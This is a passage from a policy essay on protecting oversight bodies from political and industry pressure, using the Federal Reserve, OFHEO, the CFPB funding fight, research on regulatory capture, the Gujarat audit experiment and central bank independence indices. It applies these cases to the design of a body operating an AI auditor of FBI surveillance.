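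Insulation can protect misconduct as well as independent judgement. In October 2026 prosecutors detained Matolcsy, who had run Hungary's central bank until 2025, on suspicion of breach of trust causing financial loss (Central Banking, *Former MNB governor detained in co-ordinated police action*, 2026). *Egyre többen firtatják Varga Mihály személyi felelősségét a Matolcsy-korszakban eltűnt százmilliárdokért* (Farkas, 2026) reports that more people are asking about the hundreds of billions of forints that went missing under Matolcsy, and whether Varga ignored the problem as finance minister.

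This is weaker evidence against the treaty than it may seem, because Article 14.2 allows removal for serious misconduct and critics mainly fault Varga for not acting. If the people who run an AI auditor had secure tenure, their own conduct would therefore need outside audits by someone other than the government they check.

The treaty also makes mistakes in the rules hard to correct. That is tolerable for a short rule on dismissals, which should rarely need to change. It would be far riskier for an AI system's specification, because some of its definitions will almost certainly be wrong. For example, a treaty that fixed the meaning of "query" would have protected the FBI's uncounted filter searches from correction.

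## Independent funding

A government that cannot dismiss an agency's head can still leave the agency short of money, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by giving some agencies an income that does not need a yearly vote. The main difference is that an agency that depends on a yearly vote loses its money if the legislature does nothing, whereas one with a standing income keeps it until someone changes the law.

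### Four ways to pay for an agency

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation (a law that lets an agency spend public money) | The legislature, often through a small committee; sometimes a president who withholds the money | Within a year | The amount is public, but the motive may not be |
| Fees from regulated firms | Firms that can move to another regulator; the legislature | As fast as a firm can move | Few people notice a firm's move |
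| A draw on another institution's income | The legislature; the official who has to request the money | Months for a new law, one quarter for a refusal | A law is public, but a refusal may be a short letter |
| Own earnings or an endowment | The legislature; poor investment returns | Usually slowly | A law is public |

A president can cut an appropriation even after Congress has approved it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit over the money continued.

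Fees avoid a yearly vote on the agency's budget, but they make the agency depend on whoever pays them, much as accountants depend on the companies they audit. Such fees are common in banking. In *Who pays for banking supervision?*, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) compared 90 countries and found that European bank supervisors lean more towards private funding. They found no evidence that political factors explained each country's choice of method.

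The dependence is strongest when the payer can leave. An American bank can choose between a national and a state charter, and if it switches, its fees go to a different supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal supervisors downgraded state-chartered banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. According to Sumit Agarwal's website, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) attributes part of the gap to the states' reliance on those banks' fees. But state and federal supervisors differ in other ways, so fees probably don't explain the whole gap.

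Fees might be less dangerous for an AI auditor of the FBI, because the FBI could not choose a different auditor unless the law allowed it. But if the FBI paid for each query the auditor checked, the operator body would earn more when the FBI searched more. A flat yearly fee would avoid this.

An endowment is a stock of investments whose returns pay the running costs. It is probably the hardest of the four to cut, but it is expensive to set up. A body that costs $50 million a year and can safely spend 4% of its endowment annually needs $1.25 billion at the start. If the work later costs more than the founders expected, for example because the system needs more computing power, the body has to ask for more money and loses part of its protection. Caputo proposes that AI companies similarly fund their safety teams from a pot of money that does not depend on the company's growth, so that staff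 can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their jobs.

### How the Federal Reserve pays for itself

The Federal Reserve funds itself from its earnings. The twelve regional Reserve Banks collect interest on trillions of dollars of government bonds and mortgage securities, which they bought with newly created money. They use this income to pay interest on the deposits that commercial banks keep with them, cover their running costs and pay a dividend to member banks. The board in Washington charges the Reserve Banks for its costs. The Reserve Banks send whatever remains to the Treasury, which received more than $100 billion for 2021.

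In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, and soon it was paying more interest than it received. It lost about $114 billion in 2023. Most agencies with a shortfall like that would have to stop work or ask Congress for funds. The Federal Reserve kept paying its bills by creating money, and it recorded the loss as an amount to recover from future profits before it resumes payments to the Treasury.

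An operator body could not copy this arrangement, because it could not create money. Congress can take even the Federal Reserve's funds. In 2015 it took about $19 billion from the Federal Reserve's reserves to help pay for roads, but it had to pass a law to do so, and the Federal Reserve's operating budget was unaffected.

### A regulator that needed Congress's permission to spend

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders to make more home loans. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), to make sure that the two companies could survive losses. The companies it regulated paid OFHEO's costs through a yearly charge, but only "to the extent appropriated" (HUD, *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates*), so Congress still had to vote on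 the amount every year.

OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes how the company's lobbyists worked to keep the agency poorly funded and subject to the yearly budget vote, so that it would rely on Fannie Mae for information and expertise. A January 2000 memo to Franklin Raines, the chief executive, listed budget requests the company could make, including "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process".

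Five months later, OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, asked the House Appropriations Committee for the agency's full budget. According to OFHEO's *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac Regulator Appeals to House Appropriations Committee for Full Budget* (2000), he had requested $26.77 million and a House subcommittee had approved $22 million, which was more than the year before but 18% less than he wanted. Without the rest, he could not hire six examiners, four of whom would have studied the internal models that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used to manage risk. The cut would not have saved taxpayers any money, because the two companies funded OFHEO. An operator body that could not afford to test its supplier's AI model would be in a similar position.

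After OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae in 2003, the pressure on the agency became more direct. By OFHEO's account, the company's lobbyists helped write a clause in the 2004 spending law that required the agency to spend at least 60% of its budget on examinations and related work. The clause gave lawmakers grounds to request an investigation into whether the agency had complied, and the investigators concluded that it had. In September 2004, around the time OFHEO published its first findings, the lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from the agency until it had a new director.

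They had an ally in Senator Kit Bond. CFO's *Fannie Bond lobbied on investigation* (2006) reports that he chaired the subcommittee that handled the housing department's budget and twice asked for investigations of OFHEO that year. Negotiators from the two houses eventually dropped the $10 million condition and instead urged the president, who was free to ignore them, to replace Falcon and his deputy. National Mortgage News' *Dump OFHEO officials lawmakers urge* reports that their complaints included OFHEO's failure to detect accounting irregularities at Freddie Mac.

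OFHEO had an obvious interest in blaming a company that had attacked it, but its report relies heavily on Fannie Mae's own memos, emails and notes. The open threat did not stop the examination. The SEC agreed in December 2004 that the company had broken accounting rules, and Raines left. OFHEO estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. The quieter pressure may have helped the company more, because the manipulation went back to 1998 and the special examination started only in 2003, though nobody can show that six more examiners would have found it sooner.

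OFHEO was the only federal financial regulator that depended on yearly appropriations. A budget proposal for 2003 would have ended that dependence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight* describes bills from 2003 and 2004 with the same aim, none of which became law. In July 2008, less than six weeks before the government had to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Congress merged OFHEO into a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Under *12 U.S.C. § 4516*, the FHFA's director sets and collects the companies' payments and can keep a reserve.

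The change freed the regulator from the appropriations committees but not from the president, who can dismiss its director at will. If Congress had disapproved of the director's accusation against Lisa Cook in 2025, it could not have voted the agency less money the next year, because it held no yearly vote on the agency's funding.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

OFHEO's troubles influenced the design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to enforce the laws on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. A Senate committee reported that OFHEO's experience showed why a financial regulator needs money from outside the yearly appropriations process.

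The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its funding from the Federal Reserve. Each quarter, the CFPB's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve has to transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The original law capped the yearly total at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

A trade group for payday lenders challenged this arrangement in court, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to control public spending more closely. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes. The CFPB's statute specifies both, so Congress did not have to vote on the funding each year.

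The CFPB's income was now about as secure as the law could make it, but the Supreme Court had ended its director's protection against dismissal in 2020. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director and soon made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting director. Vought requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter, saying the CFPB already had more than $700 million. He also halted most of its work. In March a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, ordered the administration to stop dismantling the agency while a lawsuit by its employees' union continued.

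Congress then cut the cap. The Senate's first draft would have reduced it to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian found that this did not qualify for the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. A cap of 6.5% qualified and became law in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending act. The most the CFPB could draw fell from about $823 million a year to about $446 million.

In November 2025 Vought told Congress that the CFPB could not legally draw any money. He relied on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* sets out the reasoning: "combined earnings" means profits, and the Federal Reserve was making losses, so it had nothing to transfer.

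The word "earnings" can mean profit, but that reading fits the rest of the law badly. The cap on the CFPB's funding depends on the Federal Reserve's expenses, not its profits. If the government were right, the Federal Reserve could shut down the CFPB by raising interest rates to fight inflation. Congress had also set a new cap of several hundred million dollars in July 2025, almost three years after the losses began, which would have made little sense if the CFPB could draw nothing.

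On 30 December Judge Jackson rejected the argument and called the funding gap "manufactured", according to Payment Expert's *US court blocks CFPB funding dispute* (2026). Banking Dive quotes her as saying that the transfers had continued "seamlessly" since 2011, including in years when the Federal Reserve's interest costs exceeded its earnings. On 9 January 2026 Vought requested $145 million but said he still disagreed with the court, according to National Law Review's *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order* (2026).

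Two more judges have since ruled the same way. In March, in a case brought by nonprofit groups, a California court held that the director has no authority to decide whether the Federal Reserve has enough earnings. The court's order has no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). In September an Oregon court ruled for a coalition of state attorneys general. According to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), the judge found that the refusal was unlawful and that it violated the constitutional separation of powers.

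The CFPB is therefore drawing money again, and Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* calls the refusal a "now-suspended policy". Vought's term ended on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, replaced him. The agency's size is still in dispute. In June the federal appeals court in Washington stopped the administration from carrying out mass layoffs. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) describes the order as a victory for the union, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes it more narrowly, as requiring the district judge to review the plan first.

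Congress could restore the CFPB's funding or restrict it further. All eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee support a bill to restore the funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In July, Vought urged a House panel to further restrict the agency's funding and powers.

### When the head does not want the money

A protected income has some value even if a hostile head can decline to collect it. Three judges held that the director had to request the funding, and the first ruled within about seven weeks of Vought's notice, before the money ran out. If the CFPB had depended on a yearly appropriation, a Congress that was willing to cut its funding cap by almost half might well have given it less than it can draw now.

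But even if a court orders a director to request money, the statute leaves the amount to the director's judgement, and a judge would find it much harder to overturn a low figure than a refusal. A director can also stop the work of an agency that has money. The CFPB had hundreds of millions of dollars in February 2025 when Vought told its staff to stop working. Its independent income protected it from outsiders who wanted to cut off its funding, but could do little against a director who shared their aim.

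The law could remove the need for a funding request by making the Federal Reserve transfer a fixed sum every quarter unless the agency's board voted for less and published its reasons. For an AI auditor, lawmakers could also reserve part of the money for particular jobs, such as outside tests of each update, so that a new head could not quietly spend it elsewhere. However, a body with fixed funding would keep receiving the same amount even if it needed less.

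The law would also have to say who can sue. The CFPB's defenders included employees who stood to lose their jobs and states that relied on its work, so they could show how the refusal harmed them. People under secret surveillance usually can't show that they were harmed. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would collect their messages. People suing over an underfunded AI auditor would face the same difficulty if the surveillance was secret. A statute could instead let a legislative committee or the auditor's own staff bring the case, though American courts might not accept every such plaintiff.

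### The power of the purse

Many people object to independent funding because they think elected representatives should decide each year whether an agency deserves its money. The yearly vote is one of the few times an unelected body has to justify itself to people voters can remove. Without it, an agency that has become wasteful or overbearing can carry on as long as its opponents lack the votes to change the law. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, made this case in his dissent from the 2024 ruling, arguing that the CFPB's arrangement let it finance its own agenda free of congressional control.

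The objection has weakened since then, because Congress cut the CFPB's income the following year with a simple majority in each house (51–50 in the Senate). Lawmakers could still limit the agency's funding, but they had to do it through a public vote on a law.

The yearly vote also does not always reflect what the legislature as a whole wants. In 2000, a House appropriations subcommittee offered OFHEO less than it had requested, although senior members of the House Banking Committee from both parties had written in support of the full amount. The Banking Committee members knew the agency's work best, but the subcommittee controlled its funding. Four years later, a company under investigation tried to use the appropriations process to remove its investigator.

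The objection is more serious when the president controls the agency. A standing income then removes Congress's easiest way of restraining the agency without making it any less responsive to the White House. The FHFA is already in this position. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the FTC, any new American agency with executive powers and a standing income probably would be too. If the president could dismiss an AI auditor's board at will, Congress might do better to keep a say over the auditor's budget than to guarantee its income.

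A multi-year appropriation would be a reasonable compromise. If the legislature funded an operator body for five years at a time, it would still regularly decide whether the body deserved support. But a committee chair who disliked one of the body's findings could not cut its budget within months, and the body could finish testing an update before the next vote.

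## Pressure from industry

Long terms, protected budgets and limits on dismissal take powers away from politicians. Companies never had those powers, so these rules do little to restrain them. Insulation can even help a company, because it prevents ministers from overruling an official who has grown too friendly with an industry.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) makes the best-known case that industries control their regulators. It argues that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly serves them. ProMarket (2021) traces part of Stigler's reasoning to Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million households $2 a year and splits the $100 million equally among five firms. A household has little reason to spend a day fighting over $2, but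 each firm gains $20 million a year and can spend some of it on lobbying and campaign donations.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars after Stigler diagnosed capture too easily. Stigler thought one could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it, but almost every rule benefits somebody. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of safety tests for new drugs, which large, established firms can afford far more easily than small ones. Large firms may therefore gain from a rule that also protects patients, and their gain doesn't show that they shaped it.

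Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims an industry has captured a regulator should do three things:

- Say what the public interest is in that case, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much of the famous evidence that industry pressure weakens regulators is inconclusive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads, because he expected the commission that enforced it to side increasingly with the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since, but it only records a prediction. Fannie Mae's campaign against its regulator, OFHEO, is stronger evidence because the company's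 own memos show intent and action, though it is less clear that the campaign weakened supervision.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that this standard will miss some real cases because intent is hard to prove. The standard seems right for accusing an existing agency, but someone designing a new one can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if lawmakers abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, which they suspect is fairly common, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains overall. An AI auditor that was lenient with one phone company but still caught the FBI's violations would be weakly captured and worth keeping.

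### Jobs after government

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it deals with. Officials may go easy on a firm they hope to join. But if firms hire former officials for their skill, ambitious officials have a reason to be tough, because winning a difficult case demonstrates that skill.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on the SEC. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged how tough a lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

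SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and had similar records on criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of specialisation in SEC defence was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC would charge the chief executive. The revolving door between the SEC and private firms therefore appears to have strengthened enforcement, or at least not weakened it.

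On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. In those cases, a firm may be paying more for contacts than for skill.

The study could also examine only cases the SEC had filed, so it would have missed any investigation that a lawyer dropped to please a future employer. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. According to Chicago Booth, POGO counted 789 notices over five years in which former SEC personnel disclosed plans to represent outside companies before the agency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

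The evidence from patents is more worrying. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

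Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2–11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which suggests that they were trying to please any firm that might hire them. The favouritism was weaker during recessions, when firms were hiring less, which would be unexpected if examiners simply liked certain firms. Later inventors cited the patents granted to future employers 21–27% less often, a common sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern without any explicit deal.

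One plausible reason SEC lawyers get tougher while patent examiners get softer is that different people see their work. A large award against a company is public, so every law firm in the field can admire it. A single patent is one decision among thousands. Supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, and the person most likely to remember a refusal is the lawyer whose application failed.

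Approving updates to an AI auditor looks like patent examination in that few outsiders could tell whether an update deserved approval, while the company that supplied it would notice every delay. If the operator body published its test results and named whoever signed them off, careful engineers would have evidence of their work to show other employers.

Firms also appoint more former regulators when an agency's rules become more restrictive for them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports a 10.3–28.9% increase in these appointments after a one-standard-deviation rise in restrictiveness. That fits with firms wanting expertise in the new rules, but they also have the most to gain from influence at such times.

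### Shared outlook

Officials can favour an industry because they have come to see the world as its members do, even if they want nothing from it. Adolph (2013), in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, used data from dozens of central banks to argue that central bankers' professional backgrounds and career hopes shape their monetary policy decisions. In *The missing politics of central banks*, Adolph describes the financial sector as a "shadow principal" of the Federal Reserve, meaning a group that officials feel pressure to please although it has no formal authority over them. Such influence matters more at an independent central bank because its officials' own preferences have more effect on policy.

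Adolph finds that the sector someone worked in before joining a central bank strongly predicts where they go afterwards. This makes it hard to tell whether a former commercial banker who favours the banks sincerely agrees with them, wants to go back, or both. The difference matters for policy because a ban on later jobs would affect only the wish to return.

The SEC may have a similar problem with shareholders' lawsuits. Its lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies and hardly ever with those who sue them. An article in ProMarket suggests the SEC's lawyers may pick up the defence lawyers' hostility to such suits and use their discretion to undercut the suits. The engineers at an operator body would probably share training, friends and professional habits with the supplier's engineers, and might sincerely accept the supplier's view that a certain rate of missed violations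 is normal. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the supplier had set out to cause it.

### Information and lobbying

Regulators learn much of what they know about a firm from the firm itself. The firm can therefore influence them without lying, by choosing which facts to volunteer and how to explain them. Fannie Mae tried to keep its regulator, OFHEO, dependent on it for information. The supplier of an AI auditor's model would start with a similar advantage, because it might at first be the only party that knows what data the model was trained on.

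An agency can reduce its dependence on firms for information by demanding records and hiring its own experts, but both cost money, and firms can lobby the legislators who set its budget. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow 2010) is about agencies that face such pressure mostly from one side. Protecting officials from dismissal does not prevent this pressure, because firms can lobby for changes to the agency's budget and statute instead.

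### Firms that can choose their supervisor

American banks can change supervisors by switching charters, and the mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which linked the move to closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals by its existing supervisor and to the Federal Reserve's criticism of one type of mortgage. Countrywide's new supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, also oversaw Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

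Banks' ability to choose their supervisor also makes supervisors hard to compare, since a lenient one may attract risky banks. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered bank every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule is fixed in advance, neither supervisor should systematically examine the bank when it is in worse condition.

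From 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings and 45% of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. In states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, more banks failed, and a larger share could not repay the money the government lent them during the financial crisis.

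Lenient supervision by state bank regulators looks like capture, and Agarwal and colleagues said in a 2012 draft that capture could explain some of the differences between states. In their 2013 version, they found no support for the revolving door as a cause. State supervisors were more lenient when they lacked money and trained staff, and when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were worried about the local economy. An underfunded AI auditor could likewise appear to favor a company when it only lacked engineers.

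### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. By 2009 a factory could reportedly buy an audit report for 10,000–15,000 rupees (roughly $200–$300), well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

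Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
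- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so it is unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors.

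The factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In 2015 the state began using software to assign auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited which factory.

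Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with repeat visits. Without those visits, better-paid auditors could still take bribes.

The regulator was already willing to punish factories once it had evidence. A protective AI system may have no such regulator to act on its reports, which could then be accurate and still lead to nothing. The experiment also ran for only two years, which gave factories and auditors little time to find ways around its rules. Even so, it is unusually good evidence, because it measured what the auditors reported, what was true and how the factories responded. It also supports the case against letting anyone under audit pay the auditor directly, as tends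 to happen when audits are funded by fees.

### What the defences cost

A cooling-off period restricts what officials can do for a time after they leave. When the SEC's former enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a one-year rule stopped him from appearing before the agency for the firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise them behind the scenes.

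A ban on working for the industry at all would close that gap but discourage people from joining the agency. Patent examiners typically earn $75,000–$104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney's starting salary can reach $160,000, so the prospect of moving on is probably part of what attracts recruits. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore caution against concluding from their results that examiners need such a ban, and add that hope of a better job may also make examiners work harder. At the SEC, where that hope seems to have made lawyers tougher, a ban could weaken enforcement as well as recruitment.

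A ban on joining only the company that supplied the AI model would deter fewer recruits than a broader ban. But patent examiners also favoured other firms that might have hired them, so engineers could still treat the supplier leniently to impress its competitors. Another option is to pay staff during a longer cooling-off period. If engineers stayed four years on average and then received a year's salary, the operator body's pay bill would rise by about a quarter.

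Asset bans are meant to stop officials from profiting personally when a company does well. The Federal Reserve barred its senior officials from buying individual shares in 2022, after a scandal over trading by two Reserve Bank presidents. Recruits can comply with such a rule fairly easily if they can sell what they own, but it could be a serious obstacle for engineers from AI start-ups, who may hold much of their wealth in shares that are hard to sell.

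Higher pay is the only one of these defences that makes recruitment easier, but it may not be enough to keep operators honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. An operator body that matched private salaries would still need someone to recheck a random sample of its tests.

Rotation is meant to stop officials from growing close to a firm. Gujarat's original audit scheme limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, but auditors still produced false reports because each new auditor also wanted the factory's business. Rotation also moves people out of jobs they know well. An operator body might have only a few engineers who understood its model well, so it would probably do better to keep them in place and rotate the outsiders who check their work.

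A public advocate is an official who argues for people who have no lobby. In the United States, such advocates represent consumers when commissions set prices for electricity and other utilities. Stein, writing on these "proxy advocates", uses rate setting as one indicator of their success, though prices also depend on fuel and other costs outside an advocate's control. Appointing an advocate doesn't restrict anyone's later career, but the advocate needs enough experts to challenge the industry's figures. Since 2015, the court that supervises the FBI's surveillance programme has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy. An AI auditor's statute could give a similar advocate the right to see each proposed update and object before the board approves it.

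Lawmakers would do well to adopt such rules before an operator body chooses a supplier, when no company yet has a contract to protect. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, warns that Congress may take a very long time to reform an agency that an industry has already captured, because it needs both the information to recognise the problem and the will to act.

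## How well insulated bodies have resisted political pressure

Long terms, protected budgets and bans on later jobs all have drawbacks, so it matters whether insulated bodies behave differently from ones that politicians control. Economists have tested this mainly on central banks, because inflation is a result they can measure. Countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but legal independence explains only part of the difference, and it has not stopped governments from trying to influence interest rates.

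### Scoring a central bank

Most later research builds on an index from *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992). The paper scores the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 points, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and combines each law's scores into a single number. The table shows how the United States scored for the 1980s.

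| Part of the law | Weight | US score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the bank: length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, other government jobs | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Policy: who sets it, who wins a conflict with the government, role in the budget | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Objectives: how much priority price stability has | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
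| Total | 1.00 | | 0.48 |

Lending to the government counts for half the score because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. The Federal Reserve scored well on lending, since it cannot make direct loans to the government, but less well on objectives, because its employment goal can conflict with stable prices. Its total score ranked fifth among 21 industrial countries, behind West Germany (0.69), Switzerland, Austria and Denmark.

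The United States scored zero for dismissal even though a president can remove a governor only for cause, probably because the index covers only the head of the bank, and the law does not expressly stop a president from taking away the chair's title. Protection from dismissal, which Lisa Cook and Rebecca Slaughter fought over in court, accounts for at most 5% of the index, so the zero has little effect on the total. A score of 0.83, which the index gives for dismissal "only for reasons not related to policy", would have raised the country's total from 0.48 to 0.52.

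*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores central bank laws in 155 countries on 42 points, including several that the 1992 index left out, such as staggered terms, the dismissal of ordinary board members and control of the bank's own budget. The points fall into six equally weighted groups, but one group contains only the bank's objectives and another contains 14 points about the governor and board. A country can therefore raise its score far more by writing price stability into the law (up to 17% of the index) than by protecting both the governor and the board from dismissal (about 2%).

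By this measure, laws have become much more protective. The average score rose from 0.46 in the 1980s to 0.67 in 2018–2023. Romelli counts 370 reforms since 1923, of which 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. A 2010 reform raised the score of the central bank serving several West African states from 0.36 to 0.81. Low-income countries now score almost as high on average as rich ones.

Any index of central bank independence depends on somebody's judgement about which rules matter. The International Monetary Fund's *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* takes its weights from a survey of 87 people, most of them central bank governors and chief lawyers. They know the rules well, but they also have an interest in how independence is measured.

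### Governor turnover

A law can also be a poor guide to practice. Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors lasted about 13 months on average.

Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. They suggest that independence suffers once a country averages more than one change every four or five years, because each new government can then choose its own governor. The two measures diverged widely in Turkey. Its law scored 0.46 in the 1980s, almost the same as the American one, but it changed governors about every two and a half years. Its inflation was around 40%, compared with 5% in the United States.

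Low turnover among central bank governors is harder to interpret, since a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor only once between 1961 and 1989, and its inflation in the 1980s was above 30%.

### What happens to inflation

In the best-known study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, reviewed this research in an April 2026 speech and noted that the lower inflation did not come with weaker or less stable growth.

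Cukierman and colleagues also found that industrial countries whose laws gave the central bank more protection tended to have lower inflation. Their estimates imply inflation of about 4% in the 1980s for a country with West Germany's law and 7.5% for one with Belgium's, which was among the least protective. (The actual figures were 3% and 5%.) In developing countries, they found no link between inflation and the law, but a strong link between inflation and turnover of central bank governors. Their estimates for the 1980s imply inflation of about 20% in a country that changed governors every five years and about 33% in one that changed them every two.

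Later studies of whether central bank independence affects inflation have had mixed results. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the earlier research in 2010 and found signs that researchers and journals had favoured positive results, but an effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this. In a separate paper that year, they found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. More recently, a 2019 study found the link only in developing economies, while a 2021 study found it only in advanced ones.

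In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors argued that the differences arise because a reform does the most good where other limits on politicians, such as courts and legislatures, are of middling strength. If those limits are already strong, the government was probably not causing much inflation before the reform, so there is little to correct. If they are very weak, the government can ignore the new law. Their data on 52 countries fitted this pattern. They also found some evidence that government spending rose where reform had brought inflation down, possibly because politicians who had lost one way of buying support turned to another.

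If the same holds for an AI auditor, a statute protecting its operators would do little in a country whose government ignores its courts. In a country with strong courts and a free press, the statute would matter less because others would already catch many violations.

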